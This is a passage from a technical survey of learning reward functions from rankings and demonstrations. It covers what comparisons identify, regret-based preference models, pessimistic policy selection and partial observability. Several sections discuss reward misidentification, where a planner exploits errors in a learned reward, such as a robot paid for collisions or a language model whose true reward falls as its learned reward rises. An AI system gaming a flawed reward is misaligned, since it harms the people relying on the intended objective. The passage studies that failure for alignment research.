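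If the ranker compares only whole trajectories that begin in the agent's possible starting states, some shaping becomes undetectable again. If the robot can start from two depots with different potentials, shaping changes the returns of trips from one relative to trips from the other, and comparing trips from both would reveal it. If both depots have the same potential *k*, shaping lowers every return by *k* and leaves the differences between returns unchanged. Skalse and colleagues prove that this restricted shaping is the only ambiguity left, apart from the rewards of transitions that the agent can never reach, so comparisons of whole trajectories are enough to find an optimal policy.

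### What demonstrations determine

Demonstrations reveal less about the reward than rankings do. A demonstrator never chooses between starting states, so any potential-based shaping of the reward goes undetected. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) traces this result to 2002 work by the economists Magnac and Thesmar. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends such results from finite problems to general state and action spaces, including continuous ones.

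If an action can lead to several next states, demonstrations leave a further ambiguity, because the demonstrator's choices depend only on the reward averaged over those states. For example, if an action succeeds half the time, the demonstrator would behave identically whether it earned 4 for success and 0 for failure, or 2 either way. The difference matters only if the odds change. If the robot moves to a place where the action succeeds 90 per cent of the time, the action is worth 3.6 under the first reward and 2 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the outcome probabilities have changed, demonstrations from the old environment do not constrain an action's expected reward in the new one. Segment comparisons avoid this ambiguity because the ranker sees which outcome occurred. The ambiguity also disappears if the reward depends only on the current state and action.

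The demonstrators discussed so far make occasional mistakes, and worse mistakes less often. A demonstrator who always acts optimally reveals even less about the reward, because any reward that makes the same actions optimal fits their behavior equally well.

| Unlimited data of this kind | What stays undetermined | Enough for an optimal policy in the same environment? |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of all segments | Rewards of impossible transitions | Yes |
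| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Shaping with one potential for all starting states; unreachable transitions | Yes |
| Noiseless comparisons of all segments | Scale and impossible transitions; in some environments, everything but the sign and order of the rewards | Not always |
| Noiseless comparisons of whole trajectories | At least scale, shaping with one potential for all starting states, and unreachable transitions | Not always |
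| Demonstrations with random mistakes | Any shaping; how reward divides among an action's outcomes; unreachable transitions | Yes |
| Optimal demonstrations | Anything that keeps the same actions optimal in the states visited | Yes |

Demonstrations are therefore enough in principle for the usual purpose of IRL, and the extra precision of comparisons matters mainly when someone reuses the reward elsewhere. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) similarly observes that many algorithms can safely ignore the ambiguity because all the compatible rewards give the same results in the use their designers had in mind. Problems arose when researchers tried to transfer a recovered reward to a new environment.

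### Why a ranker's mistakes help

A ranker who never errs can reveal less about the reward than one who sometimes does. Suppose three trajectories have returns of 0, 1 and 10 under one reward function and 0, 9 and 10 under another. A perfect ranker produces the same order under both. Now suppose the agent must choose between the middle trajectory for certain and an even gamble on the other two. The gamble has an average return of 5, so it is the better choice under the first reward function and the worse one under the second. No list of noiseless rankings of these three trajectories can settle which to choose, because the choice depends on how far apart the returns are and the rankings give only their order.

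Under the Bradley–Terry model, the ranker's mistakes reveal how far apart the returns are. If three trajectories have returns of 0, 1 and 10, the ranker prefers the middle one to the worst only 73 per cent of the time and almost never prefers it to the best. If the returns are 0, 9 and 10, the ranker nearly always prefers the middle trajectory to the worst, and prefers the best to the middle one 73 per cent of the time. Twenty repetitions of each comparison would usually be enough to tell the two cases apart.

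Measuring a large gap precisely is much harder because rankers rarely make mistakes about it. They make a mistake roughly once in 8,100 comparisons for a gap of 9, and once in 160,000 for a gap of 12. The method also depends on the exact shape of the noise, as Skalse and colleagues stress. If the mistake rate is not a logistic function of the gap, the fitted gaps will be wrong however much data there is.

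T-REX usually starts from one ranked list, which contains each pair once and has no contradictions, so it gives only the order of the trajectories. Cutting the trajectories into segments does create contradictory labels, but these reflect how often similar segments occur in better and worse trajectories, not how unsure a ranker is between two segments, so they can't replace a ranker's choice frequencies.

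How much a perfect ranker reveals about the reward depends on the environment. One of Skalse and colleagues' examples has a single state and two actions, with rewards of 1 and 1 + γ. Taking the lower-reward action twice has the same return as taking the higher-reward action once, and this tie is enough to fix the ratio between the rewards. In another example, only the first step earns a reward, and any positive value for that reward gives the same order.

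Asking directly about lotteries would also work, for example whether someone prefers the middle trajectory or a coin toss between the extremes. Unlimited comparisons of lotteries determine the reward except for its scale, the restricted shaping and its values on unreachable transitions. This result applies von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility theorem to rewards.

*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proves a similar impossibility for language models. No algorithm can always pick the most preferred of the available models from data that record only which of two responses is better. One model may improve the answers to some prompts and worsen others, and ranking the responses to each prompt does not show how to weigh the gains against the losses. The result does not contradict the proof that logistic noise reveals the sizes of preferences, because it assumes labels that give only their direction.

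### The undetermined constant

In practice, people are asked to compare segments of equal length, not a step with an empty segment. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) examines what information about the reward this loses. It calls the sum of rewards over a segment the segment's partial return. Adding a constant *c* to every reward raises the partial return of every *n*-step segment by *nc*, so the difference between the partial returns of two such segments does not change, and neither does the probability of any label.

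The constant is harmless if all episodes have the same length, because every policy gains the same amount. In a discounted task that never ends, adding a constant is a form of potential shaping, with one potential for all states. But many tasks end when the agent reaches a goal. Knox and colleagues describe a grid world that gives −1 for each step before the goal, so the best policy takes the shortest route. Adding 2 to every reward turns this into +1 per step, and the best policy then avoids the goal forever. Both rewards fit comparisons of equal-length segments equally well. They found that a reward fitted to partial returns performed catastrophically in such grid worlds unless they corrected for the constant. They suggest that this may partly explain why researchers so often force every episode to have the same length.

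Comparisons between trajectories of different lengths do constrain the constant. The robot's pavement trip takes four steps and its lawn trip takes two, so adding *c* to every reward changes the difference between their undiscounted returns from 1 to 1 + 2*c*. With *c* = −1, the lawn trip would rank higher. T-REX trains mostly on pairs of equal length, which provide no information about *c*. On Atari, it uses a sigmoid that makes every reward positive regardless of the rankings, which encourages the agent to keep the game going.

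An undetermined constant can also appear between groups of trajectories. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), when each item has its own Bradley–Terry score, comparisons determine the scores up to one added constant only if they link all the items, and scores for items without such links are not comparable. If one person ranks a robot's morning trips and another ranks its evening trips, we can't tell from the rankings whether the best morning trip was better than the worst evening one. A reward built from shared features can make the two groups comparable, as long as the same features matter in both.

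The classical condition requires a chain of wins from each item to every other, which is stricter than requiring a simple link between them. A single strict ranking never satisfies this condition because the best trajectory never loses, which is why the fitted weights in the earlier example grew without limit.

### How quickly rankings narrow the choice

Each ranked pair confines the weights of a linear reward to a half-space. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019) use this fact to argue for rankings in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*. Their method, D-REX, makes its own rankings by copying a demonstrator's policy and adding more and more noise, then fits a reward as T-REX does. They measure ambiguity as the volume of weight vectors, of length at most 1, that agree with the data.

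Proposition 1 adapts Castro's example, in which an expert has three actions and its behaviour does not show which of the two bad outcomes is worse. Ranking all three actions forces the reward to distinguish the two bad outcomes. This distinction matters if the environment changes and the expert's favourite action starts leading to one of them.

Proposition 2 compares knowing an optimal policy with knowing a complete ranking of all policies. The optimal policy gives one half-space constraint on the reward for every other policy. The complete ranking gives those constraints plus the ones between the other policies, so the volume of rewards that remain possible is the same or smaller. This is correct, but because it assumes a ranking of every policy, it does not show that a dozen ranked trajectories reveal more than a good demonstration.

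Corollary 1 is about speed. To remove *x* per cent of the volume, it suffices to have

$$k = \log_2\frac{1}{1 - x/100}$$

random half-spaces. For 99 per cent this is 6.6, so about seven comparisons would do. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that sampling random constraints on the true reward is infeasible in practice.

The formula also overstates how quickly comparisons eliminate wrong rewards when there are few features. Its derivation assumes that wrong rewards are spread evenly over the constraints, which makes each as easy to eliminate as any other. But a wrong reward close to the true one ranks few pairs differently, so it tends to remain. With two features and constraints in random directions, the average share of the volume left after *k* comparisons is 1/(*k* + 1), so seven comparisons leave 12.5 per cent and 99 leave 1 per cent.

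With a hundred features, most wrong weight vectors are nearly perpendicular to the true one, so each comparison removes about half of them and seven comparisons leave a little under 1 per cent. The remaining vectors are still about 87 degrees from the true weights on average. In many dimensions, removing 99 per cent of the volume is therefore weak evidence that the remaining rewards are close to the right one.

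Pairs from a single ranking aren't random either. If B ranks above A and C above B, the constraint for C over A is the sum of the other two, so it rules out no additional rewards. So of the 66 pairs in a ranking of 12 trajectories, only the 11 pairs of neighbours can narrow the choice of reward.

### The three trajectories again

The worked example had trajectories A = (2, 3), B = (3, 1) and C = (5, 2), where the first number counts units of progress and the second counts collisions. C ranks best and A worst. Knowing only that C is best leaves 37.5 per cent of all directions possible for the weights. The full ranking leaves 25 per cent, twice what the formula in Corollary 1 predicts for three constraints.

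Nearly 30 per cent of the rewards that remain pay the robot for collisions.

Suppose the robot can behave in a way that gives (8, 10), with more progress than any demonstration and many more collisions. Under the learned weights of (1, 0.4), this behaviour scores 12 and the best demonstration scores 5.8, so a planner that maximises the learned reward will choose it. If the true weights are (1, −1), the behaviour is worth −2, while C is worth 3 and even A is worth −1.

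A reward that penalises collisions can still favour the new behaviour. The logistic fit with a mild penalty gave weights of about (1.72, −0.57), which score the new behaviour at 8.1 and C at 7.5. The demonstrations contain between one and three collisions, and their order is compatible with a wide range of trade-offs between collisions and progress. A label ranking the new behaviour, (8, 10), below C would help, because it forces the collision weight below −0.375 times the progress weight. This excludes the logistic fit and every reward that gives collisions a positive weight. But someone would have to think of that comparison before the planner finds the behaviour.

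Choice frequencies would remove the ambiguity without any new trajectories. With true weights of (1, −1), a Bradley–Terry ranker prefers B to A 95 per cent of the time and C to B 73 per cent of the time. The log-odds are 3 and 1, so if *p* is the progress weight and *c* the collision weight, *p* − 2*c* = 3 and 2*p* + *c* = 1. The only solution is *p* = 1 and *c* = −1. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) gives the general condition that the feature differences in the data must span all the features. If every trajectory had the same number of collisions, choice frequencies could not determine the collision weight.

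Brown and colleagues also prove that the final policy outperforms the demonstrator under a condition that requires the error in the learned reward to be small.

### The regret preference model

Apart from the question of what partial return can identify, Knox and colleagues argue that it describes people's preferences poorly. They picture two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In one, the car is about to crash. In the other, it escapes a crash with a scrape. The scrape lowers the reward, but the approaching crash hasn't lowered it yet, so the car that is about to crash has the higher partial return.

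Their regret preference model scores a segment by how far its decisions fall short of optimal ones:

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_t \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big]$$

*V*\*(*s*) is the expected return from state *s* under an optimal policy, and *Q*\*(*s*, *a*) is the expected return from taking action *a* first and acting optimally afterwards. Each term is the expected return lost by taking one action instead of an optimal one. The probability of preferring one segment is the logistic function of the other segment's regret minus its own.

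For the delivery robot without discounting, the best possible return from the depot is 7. Driving onto the lawn earns −4 and leaves 10 to collect, for a total of 6, so its regret is 1. Driving onto the first pavement square has a regret of 0. The pavement step is therefore 3 points better by partial return but only 1 point better by regret.

The proof that regret labels are enough to identify the optimal policies starts with a learned reward that fits unlimited labels perfectly. This reward must order all segments by regret in the same way as the true reward. Regret is never negative, and it is zero only when every action in the segment is optimal, so the segments with the lowest regret are exactly the optimal ones under both rewards. Every optimal action in every state occurs in some optimal segment, so the two rewards have the same optimal actions everywhere and therefore the same optimal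 policies. The proof works for any ranker who picks the segment with lower regret more than half the time and chooses each segment equally often when they tie, including a ranker who never makes mistakes.

Partial return can fail this test in three settings. One is the undetermined constant in tasks that can end early, and another is noiseless labels. Knox and colleagues give an example in which a safe action earns 0 and a risky one has equal chances of winning a prize or losing 10. The risky action is right if the prize is 11 and wrong if it is 9, but partial return ranks the three outcomes in the same order either way. A ranker who follows regret would put both risky outcomes above the safe one if the prize is 11 and below it if the prize is 9, so a single label reveals the right decision.

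Even without chance events, noiseless labels can fail to show which route is better if the segments are short. Suppose one route ends after a single step with a reward of −3, and another takes two steps that earn −1 each. The longer route is better, but it would be worse if its steps earned −2 each. Someone comparing single steps would give the same labels in both cases, because −1 and −2 are both higher than −3.

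The remaining case is one-step segments with an unknown discount factor. Comparing such segments can determine the reward of each step but not how much later rewards count. The delivery robot should take the pavement without discounting and the lawn with a discount factor of 0.9, but the labels for single steps would be identical in both cases. Skalse and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the learner knows the discount factor.

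Computing a regret-based loss exactly means solving the planning problem again after every revision of the reward, because *V*\* and *Q*\* depend on the reward. Ranked data was supposed to remove this inner loop. Knox and colleagues assume exact regret in their proofs and use an approximation in their experiments.

Regret labels also reveal less about the reward than noisy partial-return labels do. Potential shaping changes *V*\* and *Q*\* by the same amount in each state, so it has no effect on regret. It follows from Skalse and colleagues' results that noisy regret labels for single steps leave the same ambiguity as demonstrations with random mistakes, including the ambiguity that can ruin transfer to a new environment. The regret model is also demanding for the ranker, who has to recognise optimal decisions and prefer a sensible gamble that failed over a foolish one that succeeded. Experiments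 are needed to find out whether people rank this way.

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) notes that the return and regret models coincide in one common case, when transitions are deterministic and both segments start in the same state and run to the end of the task. The two complete deliveries, for example, differ by 1 in both return and regret. Comparing whole episodes from a common start therefore gives the benefits of regret without a planner, but provides far fewer pairs to learn from.

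### When the noise or the rankers are unknown

A learner can infer the sizes of rewards from noise only if it knows how the noise behaves. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) gives each language-model response its own average reward and spread. Doubling all the averages and spreads leaves every choice frequency unchanged, and so does adding a constant to the averages. The paper proves that the learner can recover the averages and spreads if it also knows how often each response's reward exceeds two fixed thresholds. For instance, a response whose reward exceeds 0 in 84 per cent of judgements and exceeds 1 in half of them has an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.

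Much less survives if the ranker's attention can vary freely from pair to pair. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* also allows for rankers who lean towards one option by default. If *v* is any candidate reward, β<sub>ij</sub> the attention to a pair and ℓ<sub>ij</sub> the log-odds in the data, then a default of

$$\eta_{ij} = \ell_{ij} - \beta_{ij}(v_i - v_j)$$

reproduces the data exactly. Even the reverse of the true reward fits. This model has a free default for every pair, so it could hardly fail to fit. The version without defaults is more informative. There, any reward that agrees with the direction of each majority choice will fit, whatever its sizes, so the returns 0, 1, 10 and 0, 9, 10 again become indistinguishable.

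Pooling several rankers adds further ambiguities. In *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026), each ranker has a trust parameter that multiplies the difference in reward. Only the product affects the labels, so rescaling everyone's trust can offset a change in the reward's scale, and the data determine the reward only up to scale and an added constant. If trust can be negative, reversing the signs of the reward and everyone's trust also leaves the labels unchanged, so determining the reward's sign requires assuming that at least one ranker is honest.

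Rankers who sincerely disagree are harder to deal with. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that with two or more types of user, comparisons that don't identify the user cannot reveal which option has the higher average reward across users. Suppose three quarters of people prefer X by 1 point and a quarter prefer Y by 5. X wins about 55 per cent of comparisons, although Y is better on average by half a point. X would also win about 55 per cent if everyone preferred it by 0.2 points. Knowing which comparisons came from the same person would help to separate these cases, but pooling the data discards that information.

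One person's objectives can also conflict, such as speed and safety. Drago and colleagues let the ranker call two trajectories incomparable and fit a separate reward for each objective. If the comparisons are varied enough, they always determine the sum of the objectives. With two objectives, the labels do not show which is which or how strongly they conflict. With three or more, infinitely many sets of objectives fit the same labels.

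## Proofs about limited data and the policy that results

Unlimited noisy comparisons can determine a reward well enough to find an optimal policy. With only a few thousand, the fitted reward will contain errors, and how much harm they do depends on whether the final policy visits states where the reward is wrong. Zhu and colleagues analysed both the errors and the resulting policy for rewards that are linear in known features.

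### Accuracy on the compared pairs

Suppose that labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, *w*\* is the true weight vector, *ŵ* is the fitted one, and *d*<sub>i</sub> is the feature difference in pair *i*. Zhu and colleagues prove that with *n* independent pairs and *k* features, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big((\hat w - w^*)\cdot d_i\big)^2} \;\le\; \frac{C}{g}\sqrt{\frac{k+\log(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

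The left side is the typical error in the predicted score difference over the pairs in the data. *C* is a constant, and *g* is the smallest slope of the logistic function over the range of possible score differences. Quadrupling the number of pairs halves the bound.

The same bound holds for whole trajectories, with features summed over the steps, but *g* then shrinks exponentially as trajectories get longer. The number of pairs needed is proportional to 1/*g*². If two returns can differ by at most 2, 1/*g*² is about 91, and if they can differ by 10, it is about 490 million. These are worst-case figures, because the proof treats every pair as if its returns were as far apart as possible. The difficulty is still real, because rankers rarely make mistakes about large gaps.

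### Coverage, with two features

The bound covers only the directions in which the compared items differ. For the robot whose trajectories have two features, progress and collisions, the rankings can't determine the collision weight if every ranked trajectory has exactly one collision. This does no harm if the final policy also has exactly one collision, but if the policy can have none or ten, its choice depends on that undetermined weight.

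Coverage is how well the compared trajectories represent the behaviour that the final policy will produce. Zhu and colleagues measure the lack of it with the coefficient

$$c(\pi) = \big\|(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1/2}(\Phi_\pi - v)\big\|, \qquad \Sigma = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} d_i d_i^\top$$

where Φ<sub>π</sub> is the policy's average feature vector, *v* is a reference vector, and λ is a small positive number that keeps the inverse finite. Suppose the ranked pairs each differ by one unit of progress, and the reference trajectory has 3 units of progress and one collision. A policy with 5 units and one collision has a coefficient of about 2 for any small λ. A policy with 5 units and no collisions has a coefficient of about 10 at λ = 0.01 and 100 at λ = 0.0001.

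The reference vector is there because only differences between options affect a choice. Zhu and colleagues give the example of two actions with features (1, 1) and (1, 0). The first feature is the same for both, so it cannot affect which action is better, but without a reference it makes the coefficient grow without limit as λ shrinks. Taking the second action as the reference keeps the coefficient at or below 1.

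### Why maximising the fitted reward can fail

Zhu and colleagues construct a choice among four actions in which more data does not fix the policy. The true weights are −1 for the first feature and 0.1 for the second.

| Action | Features | True reward | Comparisons in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | −0.9 | *n* − 1 with action 2 |
| 2 | (1, 0) | −1 | *n* − 1 with action 1, one with action 3 |
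| 3 | (0, 0) | 0 | one with action 2 |
| 4 | (0, 1) | 0.1 | none |

Only one comparison, between actions 2 and 3, bears on the first feature. The ranker gets it wrong with probability 0.27. When that happens, the fitted weight on that feature is positive, and one of the two worst actions has the highest fitted reward. Choosing it loses at least 1 point compared with action 4. The loss averaged over the possible labels stays above 0.1 however large *n* is. Zhu and colleagues also simulated this example with 10 to 500 comparisons. As the number of comparisons grew, the error on the compared pairs shrank, but the policy that maximised the fitted reward stayed bad.

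The example includes only one crucial comparison, between actions 2 and 3, however many comparisons of the other kind are added. If 1 per cent of the comparisons were between actions 2 and 3, 10,000 comparisons would include a hundred of them, and the correct rankings would almost certainly outnumber the ranker's occasional mistakes. The theorem therefore concerns directions that the data barely cover, and does not show that maximising a fitted reward fails in general.

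### Pessimism

The remedy is to judge each policy by the lowest return it could plausibly have. Zhu and colleagues take every weight vector that lies within the error bound of the fitted one, and score a policy by the worst of them. This has a closed form,

$$\hat J(\pi) = \hat w\cdot(\Phi_\pi - v) - f\,c(\pi)$$

where *f* is the radius of the error bound. The method picks the policy with the highest such score. With high probability the true weights are among those considered, so the score never overstates a policy's return. The chosen policy also scores at least as well as the optimal one. Its loss is therefore no larger than the amount by which pessimism understated the optimal policy, which is at most 2*f* times that policy's coefficient.

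For this to work, the data need to cover only the optimal policy well. If they don't, the same argument holds for any other policy, so the guarantee then compares the learned policy with the best policy that the data do cover. Zhu and colleagues also prove that every method has a worst-case loss at least proportional to the coefficient times the square root of *k*/*n*.

In the four-action example, the data cover action 4 even though the ranker never compared it with anything. Action 4 differs from action 3 exactly as action 1 differs from action 2, and the ranker compared actions 1 and 2 *n* − 1 times. This coverage depends on the features being complete. If action 4 also did something that neither feature records, the coefficient would still be small, but the guarantee would be false.

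Pessimism also changes the result in the earlier example with three ranked trajectories, where the logistic fit scored a new behaviour, (8, 10), above the best trajectory C by 8.1 to 7.5. With C as the reference, the new behaviour leads by 0.6 and has a coefficient of about 6.6, so the pessimistic method keeps C for any radius above 0.09. With only three comparisons, the radius would have to be much larger than that, since the square root of *k*/*n* alone is 0.82.

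The caution also applies to improvements. When every ranked trajectory has one collision, a policy with none gets the same penalty as a policy with two. Zhu and colleagues suggest choosing further comparisons by asking about the pair whose feature difference the existing data cover worst. Here that would be a pair with different numbers of collisions.

The guarantee is harder to use with a method such as T-REX. For nonlinear rewards, the error bound contains a term that does not vanish as the data grow, and Zhu and colleagues leave open how to remove it. It is also impossible to compute the set of plausible rewards exactly with a neural network. Zhu and colleagues point to approximations, including conservative methods for offline reinforcement learning and the penalty that keeps a language model close to its original version during training.

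Each policy also has its own worst-case reward, so there is no single reward function to give the planner. For trajectories, the theorem assumes known transition probabilities, which can be used to compute any policy's average features. An obvious way to search for the best policy is to alternate between finding the worst-case reward for the current policy and improving the policy against that reward, but this brings back the kind of planning loop that ranked data had removed. Lowering each state's reward separately, according to how uncertain it is, would leave one fixed reward and require only one run of the planner, but it penalises policies more than necessary.

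### When the policy beats the demonstrator

T-REX and D-REX aim to outperform the demonstrator, and in the D-REX paper Brown and colleagues give a sufficient condition for it. Let the true reward equal the learned one plus an error ε(*s*) in each state, and let the absolute values of the learned weights add up to at most 1. The learned policy is certain to beat the demonstrator if

$$J^* - J_{\text{dem}} \;>\; \epsilon_\Phi + \frac{2\,\|\epsilon\|_\infty}{1-\gamma}$$

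Under the true reward, *J*\* is the best possible return and *J*<sub>dem</sub> is the demonstrator's average return. ε<sub>Φ</sub> is the largest gap between the feature totals of the learned and optimal policies, and ‖ε‖<sub>∞</sub> is the largest error in any state.

With a discount factor of 0.99 and an error of at most 0.01 per state, the second term is 2 × 0.01 / 0.01 = 2. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no return can exceed 100, so the demonstrator has to fall at least 2 points short of the best possible return. An error of 0.1 raises this to 20 points, and an error of 0.5 raises it to 100, where the condition can't hold for any demonstrator. A higher discount factor also makes the condition more demanding. At 0.999, an error of 0.01 requires a shortfall of 20 points.

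The term ε<sub>Φ</sub> is awkward because two policies can earn nearly the same return in very different ways. It is unnecessary in the condition if the planner finds an optimal policy for the learned reward. Under that reward, the learned policy does at least as well as the policy that is optimal for the true reward. Switching to the true reward changes either policy's return by at most ‖ε‖<sub>∞</sub>/(1 − γ), so the learned policy's true return is at most twice that amount below the optimum.

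The careless owner of the delivery robot averaged 6.1 out of a possible 7, a gap of 0.9. Without discounting, the pavement trip collects four rewards and the lawn trip two, so errors can shift the comparison by at most six times the largest error. The condition therefore holds for errors below 0.15 per state. This is stricter than necessary, since the robot would still choose the pavement with errors up to 0.25, because both routes end at the same door and any error there cancels. The condition is too strict in other cases as well. For example, a learned reward that is exactly twice the true one has large errors but yields the same optimal policy.

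A more serious difficulty is that the condition depends on the largest error in any state, including states that no demonstration visited, while the result of Zhu and colleagues concerns the typical error over the compared pairs. The largest error can be much bigger than the typical one. Suppose the learned reward is 1 too high in a single state, and that state affects one pair in 10,000. The typical error over the pairs is then 0.01, but the second term in Brown and colleagues' condition is 200, twice the largest possible return. If a planner finds a way to stay in that state, the learned reward can overstate its return by up to 100.

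This is reward misidentification, in which a reward predicts held-out rankings well but yields a bad policy. Zhu and colleagues link their negative result to a pattern others had observed in language models, where the true reward rises and then falls as training increases the learned reward.

### A counterexample, and what completes it

In Kim and colleagues' three-action case, the pairwise fit gives all the reward to the wrong action because of the likelihood. The two mixed demonstrators take action 1, the right one, instead of action 2 with a small probability ρ.

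Any reward on action 3, which only the bad demonstrator takes, lowers the probability of all three labels, so the fit gives it none. Since the rewards must add up to 1, that leaves *t* for action 1 and 1 − *t* for action 2, and the log-likelihood is

$$L(t) = 2\log\sigma\big(\rho t + (1-\rho)(1-t)\big) + \log\sigma(t)$$

With ρ = 0.01, the slope of *L* is −0.03 at *t* = 0 and −0.71 at *t* = 1. Because *L* is concave, the slope is also negative in between, so the best fit is *t* = 0, which gives action 2 the whole reward. This argument needs ρ below about 0.05, but action 2 still gets the larger share of the reward for any ρ below 0.25, so the failure does not depend on a precise choice of ρ.

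None of the three labels compares action 1 with action 2, even indirectly, so they are all correct whichever of the two has the higher reward. The two missing labels, which place the good demonstrator above each mixed one, add

$$2\log\sigma\big((1-\rho)(2t-1)\big)$$

to the log-likelihood. The slope at *t* = 1 rises from −0.71 to about +0.37. Since the sum is still concave, its slope is positive everywhere, and the fit now gives the whole reward to action 1. Even one of the two labels is enough to reverse the policy, with about 0.89 of the reward going to action 1. Kim and colleagues do not carry out this check, and it leaves their proposition intact, because they claim only that datasets exist on which the estimator fails. On this dataset, though, the missing labels cause the failure.

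Under such a tight budget, even complete comparisons can favor the wrong action. Suppose one demonstrator always takes action 1, four always take action 2 and four always take action 3, and the data compare every pair of demonstrators of different quality. This produces sixteen labels for action 2 over action 3, but only four each for action 1 over action 2 and action 1 over action 3. The best fit gives 0.56 to action 2 and 0.44 to action 1, even though every label is correct.

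Raising the budget from 1 to 2 corrects this, giving 1.10 to action 1 and 0.90 to action 2. In the original counterexample, a larger budget doesn't help because action 2 keeps the larger share at any budget. Someone who finds a suspicious reward can therefore try a larger budget first. If the ordering stays wrong, the data probably lack a comparison between the best behaviour and the merely common one.

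### Declared limits in place of rankings

Kim and colleagues propose to drop the model of the ranker. Each demonstrator comes with a declared limit on how far it falls short of optimal, and the method keeps every reward under which all the demonstrators stay within their limits. More demonstrators can only shrink this set. In the three-action example, the good demonstrator's declared limit is zero, so every remaining reward makes action 1 optimal. This result is correct, but it relies on the information that the good demonstrator is perfect, which is much stronger than the ranking method's information that this demonstrator beats the worst.

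For a finite problem, the limits and the planning equations form one linear program, whose unknowns are the rewards and the state values. Solving it avoids the repeated planning of standard IRL but requires the transition probabilities, which the pairwise loss does not need. The version for large problems uses sampled transitions and trains a second network to estimate the values.

Two theorems bound how badly the optimal policy could do under any reward that remains. In the first, the bound is small if some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally and has a small declared limit. The second allows every demonstrator to be poor, provided that at least one of them would exceed its declared limit under each seriously wrong reward. This requires the limits to be nearly exact. If a demonstrator falls 0.1 short but its declared limit is 0.5, the limit fails to rule out many wrong rewards.

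Even a small set of rewards can include degenerate ones, such as a reward that is the same everywhere. Kim and colleagues therefore choose the reward that most widely separates the demonstrators' average behaviour from that of a baseline policy known to be worse. They can also add rankings as constraints if someone can specify how much better one demonstrator is than another.

They tested the method on 20 random maps, each a 20 by 20 grid with 20 portals, some of which were useful shortcuts. They measured how far the truly optimal policy fell short under the learned reward. When each demonstrator knew about only one portal, going from one demonstrator to twenty reduced the new method's shortfall from 0.389 to 0.043. A maximum-entropy method stayed near 0.55 because it fitted the habits of demonstrators who all performed poorly. When each successive demonstrator knew about more portals, the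 shortfall was 0.002 for the new method and 0.330 for maximum entropy.

In a second test, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters learned to judge sequences of calls to five arithmetic tools. Each demonstrator could use one tool correctly. The model ranked the correct sequence above a nearly correct one 64 per cent of the time with one demonstrator and 75 per cent with five. The maximum-entropy version averaged 32 per cent, which is worse than guessing.

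Kim and colleagues give no figures for a ranking method in either test. They say that it did worse than both alternatives on the grid and left it out, partly because it needs a strict order, which demonstrators who know different portals may not have. The experiments are therefore good evidence against fitting the average of several poor demonstrators, but little evidence of how the method compares with learning from a full and accurate ranking.

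### Saying how much better

A ranker who can say how much better one trajectory is than another gives far more information per comparison. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) assume such experts in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They learn a separate reward for each of several values, such as efficiency and sustainability, and model a person's overall reward as a weighted sum of these rewards.

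In the paper's example, a route through the city scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, and a motorway route scores −2.1 and −1.2. A traveller who cares twice as much about efficiency has weights of 2/3 and 1/3 and slightly prefers the motorway. That preference shows only that the weight on efficiency, *a*, is below about 0.73. If the traveller can also say that the motorway is better by 0.067, then 0.8 − 1.1*a* = 0.067, which gives *a* = 2/3.

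One number was enough because the two weights add up to 1. With *m* values and exact answers, *m* − 1 such comparisons determine all the weights if their feature differences are varied enough. But the traveller must answer on the same scale as the scores, and misjudging the gap by 0.1 shifts the weight by 0.09.

### When the state is hidden

All these results assume that the learner sees everything the reward depends on. Suppose the delivery robot's camera shows a closed door, and leaving a parcel is worth 10 if someone is at home and 2 if nobody is. If the robot heard footsteps a minute ago, the chance that someone is at home might be 90 per cent, and the expected reward 9.2. If it heard nothing, the chance might be 10 per cent, and the expected reward 2.8. A reward that depends only on the current image has to give both cases the same number, however many rankings the learner is given.

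*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) replaces the image with a belief, the probability of each hidden state given everything observed so far. Computing a belief requires a model of how the hidden state changes and what the robot observes in each state. The pairwise loss had made such a model unnecessary, but it is needed again when states are hidden. The model is learned from data, so its errors distort the beliefs, the features computed from them, and finally the reward.

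These errors could build up, because each belief is calculated from the one before. Zolnouri and Cayci prove that they stay bounded on average if

$$\alpha = (1-\kappa_P)(4-3\kappa_\Phi) < 1$$

Here κ<sub>P</sub> is the smallest overlap between the next-state distributions of any two hidden states under the same action, and κ<sub>Φ</sub> is the smallest overlap between their observation distributions. Overlap in the transitions makes the current state depend less on earlier ones, so old errors in the belief fade. If κ<sub>P</sub> is 0.8 and κ<sub>Φ</sub> is 0.5, then α is 0.5, and the expected error in the belief is at most twice the error that the model's inaccuracy adds in one step.

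The condition is restrictive. If actions have deterministic outcomes and two hidden states lead to different places, κ<sub>P</sub> is zero and α is at least 1, regardless of the observations. Many robot tasks are close to this case. The theorem does not cover such tasks, though beliefs may still be accurate in them because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

The resulting bound on the reward error has a part that shrinks as people label more pairs, a part that comes from the inaccurate model, and a part due to regularisation. More labels do not reduce the second part, but better dynamics data can, and the robot can collect that data without a person to rank pairs. The learner still does not need to run the planner, because the beliefs do not depend on the reward. It computes them once for each trajectory and then fits the classifier as before.

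## Simulations in which the true score is known

The proofs give upper bounds on the harm that errors in a learned reward can do, but these bounds are too loose to predict what happens when a neural network learns from a dozen ranked trajectories. Simulations can test this directly if the experimenter knows the true score, gives the learner only a ranking, and then grades the resulting policy by the true score.

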